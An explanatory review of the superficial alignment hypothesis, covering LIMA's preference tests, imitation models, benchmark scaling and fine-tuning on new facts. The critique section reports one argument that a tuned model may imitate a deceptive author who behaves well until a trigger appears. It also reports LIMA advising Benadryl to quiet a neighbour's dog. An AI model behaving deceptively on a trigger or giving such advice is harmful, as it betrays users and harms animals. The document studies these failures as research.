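# The superficial alignment hypothesis and the debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches or elicits

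## The 2023 hypothesis and the training stages it is about

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a large language model gains almost all of its knowledge and skill in the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict text. On this view, the later stages, which turn the model into a chat assistant, mostly determine how it presents its answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named and formulated the hypothesis in *LIMA*, and tested it with a chat model tuned on only 1,000 examples.

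In 2025 a similar argument began over reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about whether that training teaches new abilities or elicits (brings out) ones the model already had. The answer affects how much developers can expect to gain from later training. It also affects how far to trust a test that finds an ability missing, since a little more training might bring it out.

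### From raw text to an assistant

Developers begin with pretraining. They collect a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, training lowers the loss

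L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where θ stands for the parameters and x_t for the token at position t. Nobody labels the facts or marks the proofs. But a model that has absorbed some chemistry will predict the next line of a chemistry textbook better than one that hasn't, so a good deal of chemistry ends up in the parameters.

The product of this stage is a base model. It continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at the AI company OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If you ask GPT-3, a base model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. GPT-3 predicts how a page continues, and a web page containing that request could easily be a list of such requests. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI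 had tuned to follow instructions, gives a reply that starts "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". GPT-3's pretraining data presumably included many accounts of Apollo 11, so it is hard to believe that the tuning taught InstructGPT anything about the Moon. This is the intuition behind the hypothesis.

All training after pretraining is called post-training. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write or collect prompts with good responses and the model trains on them with much the same next-token loss as before. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how this worked for InstructGPT. Labelers first wrote demonstrations for SFT. They then compared pairs of model outputs, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which output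 a labeler would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model is very unlikely to have known more than the larger one, so training can make people like a model's responses much more without adding to its knowledge.

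In late 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which they added after SFT and preference tuning in *Tülu 3*, a family of openly documented models. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution of a maths problem. The model receives a reward only if the response passes.

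These stages affect a model differently. In the largest Tülu 3 model, preference tuning raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chat responses, from 30.4 to 49.8. It also lowered the score on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR then raised the MATH score to 67.3 and barely changed the AlpacaEval score. Zhou and colleagues wrote when post-training meant SFT and RLHF, so a claim about those two stages may not apply to RLVR.

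SFT and reinforcement learning also differ in mechanism, and much of the later dispute depends on this difference. SFT can train a model on text that it would never have written, while reinforcement learning scores text that the model itself wrote. If a model never produces a correct solution, a check for correctness has nothing to reward, so reinforcement learning has to start from something the model already does at least occasionally. It is less clear whether the method is also limited to such behavior, because each round of training changes what the model is likely to write in the next.

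### The wording and what it leaves open

OpenAI had already suggested a version of the idea when it described InstructGPT. It said one way to think of the training is that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. It argued that the procedure could teach only a limited amount because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That is suggestive, but a small amount of well-aimed training might still teach something, and the argument gets weaker as developers do more post-training.

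Zhou and colleagues turned the idea into a general hypothesis. They wrote that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If this is right, they added, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

"Alignment" here means tuning a base model to behave like a helpful assistant. In AI safety, the word usually refers to the much wider question of whether a system has safe goals, which the hypothesis does not cover. To avoid this confusion, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes models as "adapted" to a task and keeps the hypothesis's old name only for historical reasons.

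The two sentences make several claims, and some could be true while others are false. One claim is about knowledge, such as the fact that Palikir is the capital of Micronesia. Another is about capabilities, such as carrying a calculation through eight steps without a mistake. A third is that tuning teaches format. A month of training on arithmetic might add no facts to a model and still make it much better at arithmetic, in which case pretraining supplied the knowledge but only part of the capability.

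The prediction about small training sets follows from the hypothesis. If tuning teaches only a format, and formats are easy to learn, then a few examples should be enough. But success with a few examples does not prove that the model already had the ability, since a quick learner can pick up something new from a handful of cases. A person who knows algebra, for instance, can learn a new trick from one worked example.

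Critics and defenders also lack precise definitions of "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats", as Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out. If a model learns in tuning to write out its working before it answers, that could count as a format, because it is a way of laying out a response, or as a capability, because it tends to raise maths scores. Zhou and colleagues encountered this ambiguity themselves when they found that a consistent response style improved their model and guessed that the style helped it to form a chain of thought. A large jump in maths scores after tuning could therefore fit the hypothesis or be a counterexample to it, depending on how "format" is defined.

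The hypothesis also doesn't quantify "almost entirely" or "rather small", which leaves room for stricter versions. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, split it into three claims: that a model learns its knowledge entirely in pretraining, that post-training is largely about style and adds no new capabilities, and that a small number of examples can saturate performance on a task. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". But their first claim drops the word "almost", and saturating performance on a task is a much higher bar than tuning a model "sufficiently". The two papers disagree partly about results and partly because of this restatement.

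### Where the small-data idea came from

Zhou and colleagues cite *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, by Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021), for the corollary. Omer Levy co-wrote both papers. The earlier paper examined whether enlarging a model or collecting more examples for it helps more. The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of Google's T5 language model, from 77 million to 3 billion parameters, on 12 tasks with 32 to 2,048 examples each.

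The answer depended on the format of the task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, 96 extra examples brought a model with 800 million parameters roughly level with GPT-3, which is over 200 times larger. On TriviaQA, where the model has to recall the answer with no passage or options, going from 32 examples to 2,048 changed the score by less than 2 points, while each of the last two increases in model size roughly doubled it. The researchers then removed the options from multiple-choice questions, and extra examples largely stopped helping.

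Kirstain and colleagues conjectured that small training sets can teach a model answering strategies but not new facts. In their example, a model that has to choose between Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir, the correct answer, can rule out the two famous capitals and guess between the others. It can learn to do this from a modest training set. To answer without any options, it must have seen the fact before.

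This is good support for the part of the hypothesis about knowledge, but it fits less well with the part about capabilities, because elimination is more than a format and, by their account, the model learns it in fine-tuning. The cited paper shows that a small amount of data can have a large effect, but leaves open whether the data elicits an existing ability or teaches a new one.

### What "already in the base model" can mean

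The same ambiguity came back with reasoning models. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the reasoning model o1, that large-scale reinforcement learning "teaches the model how to think productively". Two years earlier, it had used the word "unlocks" to describe the effect of post-training. Nathan Lambert, first author on the Tülu 3 paper, argued for elicitation in his 2025 Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He rejects the 2023 hypothesis as worded, because he considers the changes that reinforcement learning makes far from superficial, but still holds that it mostly strengthens behaviours that were latent after pretraining. He admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and suggests that it is often safer to assume the model encountered it in pretraining. That assumption makes the elicitation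 view rather difficult to refute.

Part of the trouble is that people who say an ability was "already in" a base model can mean at least three things:

- The ability is cheap to bring out by training. A few examples are enough, or a change to a few of the parameters.
- It takes no training at all. Someone finds a prompt, or a different way of sampling from the model, and the ability shows.
- It turns up somewhere among many samples. The base model usually fails, but draw enough answers and one of them is right.

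A made-up example shows how these can conflict. Suppose a warehouse labels each box with the supplier's initials followed by the weight in grams written backwards, so that a 4,750-gram box from Hale Pike gets HP0574. The rule appears nowhere in the pretraining text. A base model asked a thousand times to label a box produces something that looks like a label but is wrong every time. Fine-tuning it on fifty labelled boxes makes it nearly perfect, because it could already copy initials and reverse digits. So the ability was absent from the samples, yet a little fine-tuning brought it out. Putting the rule in the prompt would also work, with no training, though it is debatable whether such a prompt elicits the ability or supplies it.

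The same model might also be given some hard number puzzles, each of which it solves on average once in 200 attempts. The chance of at least one correct answer in 1,000 attempts at a puzzle is 1 − 0.995^1000, or a little over 99%, so the samples will almost always include a correct answer. But if no prompt anyone tries makes a noticeable difference, and fine-tuning on a thousand worked solutions barely helps, the puzzles fail both of the tests that the warehouse labels passed.

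Reinforcement learning would make no progress on the labels, because no attempt ever earns a reward. Some attempts at the puzzles do earn one, and after a long run the model might solve four in five at the first attempt. Anyone using the model would be right to say that it had learned to do the puzzles, and a researcher who counts the puzzles it can solve within 1,000 attempts would be right to say that training had added almost none.

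### The main papers in order

- **May 2023:** Zhou and colleagues publish LIMA and state the hypothesis.
- **December 2023:** Lin and colleagues compare base and tuned models token by token, and use a prompt alone to make a base model follow instructions.
- **2024:** Raghavendra and colleagues test the hypothesis on benchmarks, with growing amounts of fine-tuning data.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built with large-scale reinforcement learning.
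- **February 2025:** The LIMO paper extends the "less is more" claim from chat to mathematical reasoning.
- **April 2025:** Yue and colleagues use repeated sampling to ask whether RLVR takes a model beyond its base.
- **February 2026:** Vergara-Browne and colleagues redefine the hypothesis in terms of the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task.

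## Preference comparisons: the LIMA experiment

In 2023 the main evidence for the hypothesis came from people judging which of two chatbot responses they preferred. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples with no reinforcement learning. They compared the resulting model, LIMA, with chatbots, most of which had gone through far more post-training.

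### The thousand examples

The paper describes the training set as 750 examples from community websites and 250 that the researchers wrote themselves. But according to its own table, 50 of those 250 come from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers only lightly edited these 50.

| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
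| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The whole set is about 750,000 tokens, and wikiHow articles make up nearly half of it because they are much longer than the rest.

The researchers wanted varied prompts, with responses in one consistent style. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they took highly rated questions and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. They picked the Reddit stories by hand because the most popular posts there are often jokes. In the answers they wrote themselves, they usually acknowledged the question before answering it. For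 the 13 toxic or malicious prompts, they wrote partial or full refusals with an explanation.

The training set is small, but a lot of human judgement went into it, including the votes of thousands of Stack Exchange users. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the work of building such a set is hard to scale up.

Training took up to 15 passes over the data in batches of 32, which comes to fewer than 500 updates of the model. As training went on, LIMA got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, which is normally a sign of overfitting and a reason to stop, but ChatGPT gave its responses higher and higher grades. The researchers therefore chose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes, using 50 prompts they had set aside. The mismatch was an early hint that what judges reward can differ from what the training loss measures.

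### What the judges preferred

The main test used 300 new prompts, 70 from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit and 230 written by a second group of the paper's authors. LIMA and five other models each gave one response per prompt. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and could choose one as "significantly better" or choose neither.

Four of the opponents were commercial models as they stood in April 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and its older DaVinci003, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The researchers made the fifth, Alpaca 65B, by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on a public set of 52,000 machine-generated examples. The first four columns below give percentages of all comparisons, and the last excludes ties.

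| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither | Opponent better | LIMA equal or preferred | LIMA's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 43 | 24 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 46 | 31 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 58 | 44 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 65 | 56 |
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 74 | 67 |

The "equal or preferred" figures for GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003 in the paper's abstract are accurate, but they count every tie in LIMA's favour. If ties count in GPT-4's favour instead, GPT-4 is equal or preferred to LIMA in 82% of cases. LIMA was "equal or preferred" to Bard 58% of the time, yet judges who chose one response over the other chose Bard's more often. A tie also doesn't mean that the judge thought the responses equally good, since someone who slightly preferred GPT-4's response would have had to choose "neither".

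LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 matters most to the argument because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF, but the lead is fairly small. If each prompt received one verdict, LIMA won about 132 comparisons and lost 105. Two equally popular models would produce a gap at least that large slightly less than 10% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues ran the comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, the gap was much wider, at 54% to 23%. GPT-4 also preferred LIMA's responses to its own 19% of the time. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges about as often as they agreed with each other, roughly 80% of the time.

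The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses on their own, without a comparison. They rated 50% excellent and 38% acceptable, and judged that the other 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. The training set contained examples similar in format to 43 of these prompts. To test LIMA without such examples, the researchers graded its responses to 20 prompts of unfamiliar kinds, such as a request for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin. LIMA did about as well on these, with 45% excellent and 20% failures, though 20 is a small sample.

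### Varying the data

To find out what mattered in the training data, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model averaged 3.83 when trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers, 3.33 on 2,000 unfiltered ones, and 3.49 on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The researchers concluded that quality and diversity both help. More data apparently didn't help, since the grade stayed roughly flat when they increased the filtered answers from 2,000 to 32,000.

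Whether this last result is good evidence that there is little to learn in fine-tuning depends heavily on what the grade measures. The instructions Zhou and colleagues gave ChatGPT, which they print, describe six levels in terms of how relevant, clear, complete, detailed and insightful a response is, but not whether it is correct. To earn a 6, a response must use headings, bullet points or numbered lists. An insightful but poorly organised response gets a 5. Much of the filter on the training data similarly checks length and tone. The flat line therefore shows that 30,000 extra Stack Exchange answers didn't make a small model's responses look more helpful to ChatGPT. The model could have learned a fair amount of chemistry from them without its grade changing.

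A separate experiment tested LIMA in conversation. The model could hold a limited conversation even though each of its training examples consisted of one prompt and one response. Over ten live chats, the researchers rated 45.2% of its turns excellent, but 15 of 42 turns failed, and in six of the chats it lost track of the conversation within three exchanges. They then wrote or adapted 30 dialogues, added them to the original 1,000 examples and fine-tuned LLaMA again from the start. The retrained model produced excellent responses in 76.1% of turns and failed in only 1 of 46.

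In early trials, LIMA did poorly when asked for documents with a particular structure. Adding six training examples with formatting constraints improved this greatly. The model could then write a marketing plan with the sections the user had asked for, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

### From the scores to the hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues take the comparisons as strong support for the hypothesis, because so few examples were enough "to compete with the state of the art". But the comparisons don't isolate the effect of post-training, because GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 were all built on different base models from LIMA's. LIMA may have lost to GPT-4 because LLaMA had learned less in pretraining than GPT-4's base model, which would fit the hypothesis. Or it may have lost because OpenAI's extra post-training added something that 1,000 examples can't, which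 would count against the hypothesis. LIMA's win over DaVinci003 is just as ambiguous, since LLaMA may have been the better base model.

A cleaner experiment would start from one base model, train one copy on the 1,000 examples and another with a full course of SFT and RLHF, and compare the two. The paper's closest comparison is with Alpaca 65B, which has the same base model as LIMA. LIMA won easily, with 1,000 examples to Alpaca's 52,000, but Alpaca's examples were machine-generated while LIMA's came from careful people. The result is good evidence that a few good examples can beat many worse ones. Since neither model had any RLHF, it doesn't show how training on those few examples compares with RLHF.

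The dialogue experiment is stronger in this respect because the two versions of LIMA differ only in the 30 added conversations. LLaMA had presumably seen an enormous number of interviews, scripts and forum threads in pretraining, so it is unlikely to have learned what a conversation is from 30 more. Even the version trained without them produced many excellent turns. However, the experiment used only ten chats, and the researchers graded them themselves.

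Zhou and colleagues call the improvement a "leap in capability" and argue that the capability must have come from pretraining because so little data brought it out. But a chatbot that fails in a third of its turns is a much worse conversationalist than one that fails in a fiftieth. If reliability is part of capability, the 30 dialogues supplied some of the capability; otherwise, they only brought out what was already there. The experiment can't decide between these descriptions because both predict the same results.

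### A critique and its replies

Soon after the paper came out, Cleo Nardo's scathing LessWrong post *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* (2023) objected to the "equal or preferred" figures and offered another way to handle ties. It assumes that the strength of judges' preferences follows a bell curve and that judges choose "neither" when their preference is weak. Under these assumptions, the shares of wins and losses imply that judges forced to choose would prefer LIMA 29% of the time against GPT-4, 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard and 54% against DaVinci003. Dropping the ties gives similar figures. Given the 29% result, describing LIMA as "competitive with GPT-4" seems generous.

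Nardo's larger complaint is that the paper contains no benchmark tests, because users care whether a chatbot can pass a law exam or write code that does what they asked, and a crowd worker's preference is a poor guide to either. One commenter replied that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, which are often badly designed and may have leaked into the training data. Another pointed out that MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam Nardo had suggested, measures capability, so this sort of tuning shouldn't be expected to raise the score.

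The second reply is a fair defence of LIMA as a chatbot, but it makes the missing benchmarks a bigger gap in the evidence for the hypothesis. If capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, LIMA and the untuned LLaMA should get about the same MMLU score, provided the test presents the questions in a form that both can handle. Zhou and colleagues could have tested this easily, but they don't report any results for the untuned model.

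The post also criticizes the test prompts, particularly those for safety. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, and to 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. In one failure, a user asks what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, and LIMA recommends Benadryl. The researchers wrote most of the test prompts themselves and didn't run the safety set on the other models, so it is hard to tell whether 80% is good. The main set of 300 prompts has a milder version of this problem. Zhou and colleagues removed some "problematic" prompts from it, and they acknowledge that the people who wrote the training prompts and those who wrote the test prompts had been in close contact and shared some assumptions. That may have given LIMA a slight advantage over models trained on prompts written by other people.

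Under the heading *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, Nardo goes on to attack the corollary that a small set of examples is enough. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A base model has learned to imitate everyone who contributed to its training text, including people who are dishonest or malicious.
2. Fine-tuning on good responses makes the model favour the kinds of author who would have written them.
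3. A deceptive author who behaves well until some trigger appears would have written the same good responses.
4. So the examples can't rule that author out, and the tuned model may still behave badly when the trigger comes.

Nardo thinks that RLHF can in theory escape this, because it stops the model from being purely a predictor of text.

A commenter objected that the hypothesis never implied that bad responses would be eliminated. Nardo answered that if the corollary is false, so is the hypothesis, but conceded that Zhou and colleagues never define "sufficiently". If a model that responds safely 80% of the time counts as sufficiently tuned, Nardo's argument doesn't apply to their claim.

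The objection seems right, and the argument has two further problems. Step 3 applies to a million examples as much as to a thousand, so the argument counts against supervised fine-tuning in general and gives no reason to think that small sets are especially bad. The argument also concerns what a model is inclined to do, while the hypothesis is about where its knowledge and capabilities come from. A base model full of latent villains that light tuning can't remove would be bad for safety, but it would fit rather well with the idea that tuning is superficial.

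Zhou and colleagues admit that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt "can often lead to a weak response". Perhaps much of the benefit of heavier post-training is this kind of reliability, which a test with one response to each of 300 mostly non-adversarial prompts tends to understate.

### Raters and imitation models

In the same month, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) strongly supported the suspicion that judges reward style. The study examined the then popular practice of fine-tuning a small open model on ChatGPT's outputs. The researchers collected tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers from public sources and fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on them, including two sizes of LLaMA. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' responses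 with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the best imitation model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

The researchers were also impressed until they ran benchmarks. The imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on MMLU, on a programming test and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. On Natural Questions, imitation training lowered the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 17% to 10% and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

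The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily tuned model 81%, about as often as a second sample from ChatGPT. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. The imitation model gives an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT does, but the content is completely wrong. The crowd workers could not easily notice such errors. Gudibande and colleagues had even left coding prompts out of the comparison because crowd workers couldn't check them reliably.

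Some of the drop on Natural Questions may also be due to style. The test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one, which penalizes a model that has just learned to be chatty. Gudibande and colleagues suspect such a conflict between conversational training and the benchmarks. They also fine-tuned the models on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, and the scores rose to 22% and 27%. The models may have learned new facts from this data or only learned to answer briefly, and the scores alone don't show which. So the drop doesn't prove that the imitation models forgot anything. Still, there is little sign that broad imitation taught them facts, and a larger base model helped far more than additional imitation data.

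This partly supports and partly undermines the 2023 hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities and that light fine-tuning helps a model express what it already knows. Zhou and colleagues make a very similar claim, but Gudibande and colleagues have better evidence for it than LIMA provides, because they compare each tuned model with its own base model on questions that have right answers.

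But the same experiment weakens Zhou and colleagues' case. If raters can place a 13-billion-parameter imitation model near ChatGPT even though it knows much less, then LIMA's score against GPT-4 is weak evidence of how much LIMA knows. Using GPT-4 as a second judge doesn't help much, because its ratings in the imitation study followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. LIMA's raters may not have been fooled, since LIMA had a much larger base model and its examples came mostly from people who knew their subjects, but the ratings would have looked much the same either way.

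### How much a judge can see

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B only 50%, but judges prefer B's style. If a judge notices a mistake in just one of the two responses, they pick the other. Otherwise they go by style and choose B 60% of the time. With these same two models, B wins about 56% of comparisons if judges notice 20% of mistakes, but only about 42% if they notice 90%.

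Preference tests are therefore most informative about abilities that a reader can check by reading. Anyone can see whether a chatbot has lost track of a conversation or left out a section of a marketing plan, so LIMA's gains on these tasks are probably real. But a crowd worker with only a few minutes will often miss a flaw in a proof or an unsafe drug dose. Preference and accuracy can even move in opposite directions, as they did in the largest Tülu 3 model during preference tuning.

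Better judges would solve only part of this problem. Experts with unlimited time could establish that LIMA's answer is correct, but not whether LLaMA could already give it before fine-tuning or learned to from the 1,000 examples. Finding that out requires testing the base model on the same questions.

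## Benchmark scores as fine-tuning data grows

In 2024, Raghavendra and colleagues ran the benchmark tests that LIMA lacked. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples for one task at a time, and scored the resulting models on standard tests. Scores were mostly still rising at the largest number of examples, whereas they should have jumped early and then flattened if a small set were enough.

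The study covered four kinds of task. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems, with about 7,500 for training. SubQA has "multihop" questions, which require recalling one fact to find another. For example, a model asked what government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* has to recall that Shirley Temple played her, and then recall Temple's career. The other two tasks were programming and following detailed instructions. Training sets grew in steps from 100 examples to 10,000, or to as many as the task had. The test prompts contained no worked examples.

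### The fitted curve

The researchers fitted the scores with a power law,

P = a · D^(1/b)

where P is the score in per cent, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. With 1,000 examples the formula gives 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66), or about 48%, close to the 46.5% that the researchers measured in a separate comparison. With all 7,500 it gives about 62%. Ten times as much data always multiplies the score by 1.35.

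The same formula predicts a score of 100% at about 278,000 examples and impossible scores above 100% after that, so the real curve must flatten before then. With no examples, it predicts a score of zero whatever the base model can do, yet the base model's ability is the point in dispute. Each curve is fitted to five or six training set sizes, and a curve that levels off at 80% would probably fit about as well. It is safer to conclude only that scores were still rising.

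According to the fitted curves, increasing the fine-tuning data from 100 to 7,500 examples raises a Llama-3 model's maths score from 35% to 62%. For programming, going from 100 to 10,000 examples raises the same model's score only from 33% to 40%. The programming result looks much closer to what the 2023 hypothesis predicts.

Pretraining also clearly affected the results. The better base model for a task stayed ahead at every size of training set. According to the fitted curves for different model sizes, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 reaches about 53% on GSM8K with 100 examples, while the 8-billion-parameter version needs about 2,500 to match that. Some base models might have seen GSM8K's test questions in pretraining, so the researchers repeated the maths test on GSM1k, a private set written in the same style, and found a similar trend.

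All this counts against the stricter claim that a few examples *saturate* a task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the target score must be part of the definition, since the first 48% may be easy to reach and the next 14 points hard.

### Style and accuracy on the same questions

Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on LIMA's 1,000 training examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a maths benchmark. The LIMA-trained model scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the maths-trained model scored 46.5%. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the two models' answers, following the judging instructions from the LIMA paper. GPT-4o chose the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's answer 0.24% of the time, or on about three of the 1,319 problems.

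The maths-trained model writes terse sub-questions and sums, followed by a number, while the LIMA-trained model sounds like a chatbot. A judge who rewards the chatbot style will rank the less accurate model higher, much as the crowd workers did with imitations of ChatGPT. But on the multihop questions, the task-trained model was more accurate, by 36% to 21%, and GPT-4o also preferred it, by 57% to 20%.

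Both models in this comparison started from the same base model, unlike those in most of LIMA's comparisons. After each was tuned on 1,000 examples, their scores were 32 points apart, so a general chat set doesn't bring out everything a base model can be made to do. But 1,000 maths problems are also "a rather small set of examples", and they tripled the score. A defender of the hypothesis could say that they taught the model to write out the steps, which is the format grade-school maths needs.

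To find out whether format explains the gains, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers, allowing several types per answer, from the untuned Llama-3 models and from versions tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Format errors, such as a missing marker before the final answer, fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more data. The researchers infer that a model doesn't learn its capabilities entirely in pretraining.

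They support this with correlations across the versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, where the total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 for maths and 0.99 for multihop questions) more closely than format errors (0.93 and 0.83). These correlations are much weaker evidence than they look. Each comes from four versions of one model, and any two quantities that both fall across four points will correlate strongly. The researchers also gave GPT-4o only wrong answers. Once the fine-tuned model gets the layout right, any wrong answer must contain an error in reasoning or arithmetic, so a fall in reasoning errors is almost the same thing as a rise in accuracy.

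The early levelling-off of format errors is more informative, because it makes it hard to attribute the gains after the first 100 examples to layout. Those gains could still come from other habits that someone might call style, like taking one small step at a time or rereading the question.

### New facts

The hypothesis's claim about knowledge needs a different test, using facts that can't have been in the model's pretraining data. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote two questions about each. One asks for the fact directly, such as which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023 (Miley Cyrus). The other requires a further step, such as identifying that artist's father.

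They tested the base model and a version they had first fine-tuned on multihop questions containing no recent news. They then gave each model the events either by fine-tuning it on the direct questions and their answers or by putting the relevant event in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| | Base model, direct | Base model, multihop | Reasoning-tuned, direct | Reasoning-tuned, multihop |
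|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the events | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| After fine-tuning on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

So fine-tuning can put new facts into a model. There is only weak evidence for the researchers' further claim that training a model to reason first helps it absorb them. They cite the reasoning-tuned model's score of 55% on the multihop questions, against the base model's 37%, but the reasoning-tuned model was already 15 points ahead before either was trained on the news. Fine-tuning widened the gap to 18 points, and with 100 questions a 3-point change could easily be chance.

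The bottom row is better evidence. Reading the event raised the base model's multihop score by 22 points and the reasoning-tuned model's by 44. Some of that difference must still come from the form of the answers, since the base model got only 49% of the *direct* questions right even when the text it was given contained the answer.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the downsides of teaching facts this way in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and questions made from a public database of facts, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They first sorted the questions by how well the base model knew the answers, asking each one with ten different prompts and taking the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was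 correct, which was true of 36% of the questions. They graded the rest by how reliably the model gave the right answer.

They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had memorised all the training examples, and with a half-and-half mixture its test accuracy had dropped from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy fell much further when the training data contained only unknown facts. On facts that the base model had always got right, it dropped from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8%.

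Gekhman and colleagues take the slow learning as support for the view that models get their knowledge mostly from pretraining. It does support that view, but fine-tuning can still teach new facts, and a later study shows that much of the resulting loss of accuracy on known facts is avoidable. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a small Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. The model learned about 95% of the new facts, while its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points from its peak. When the researchers penalized the model for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier snapshot, it learned nearly as many new facts and lost only about 2 points.

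In another run, they let training change only the model's attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. The model still learned to answer in the right form, scoring 95% on the known training facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. This is close to Zhou and colleagues' view that fine-tuning teaches form rather than knowledge, but it happened only because the researchers restricted which layers could change. When every layer could change, the model learned form and facts together.

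The damage doesn't seem to come from limited model capacity either. Even a million new facts about random identifiers did almost no harm, but facts about invented places with city-like names disrupted the model's knowledge of real cities.

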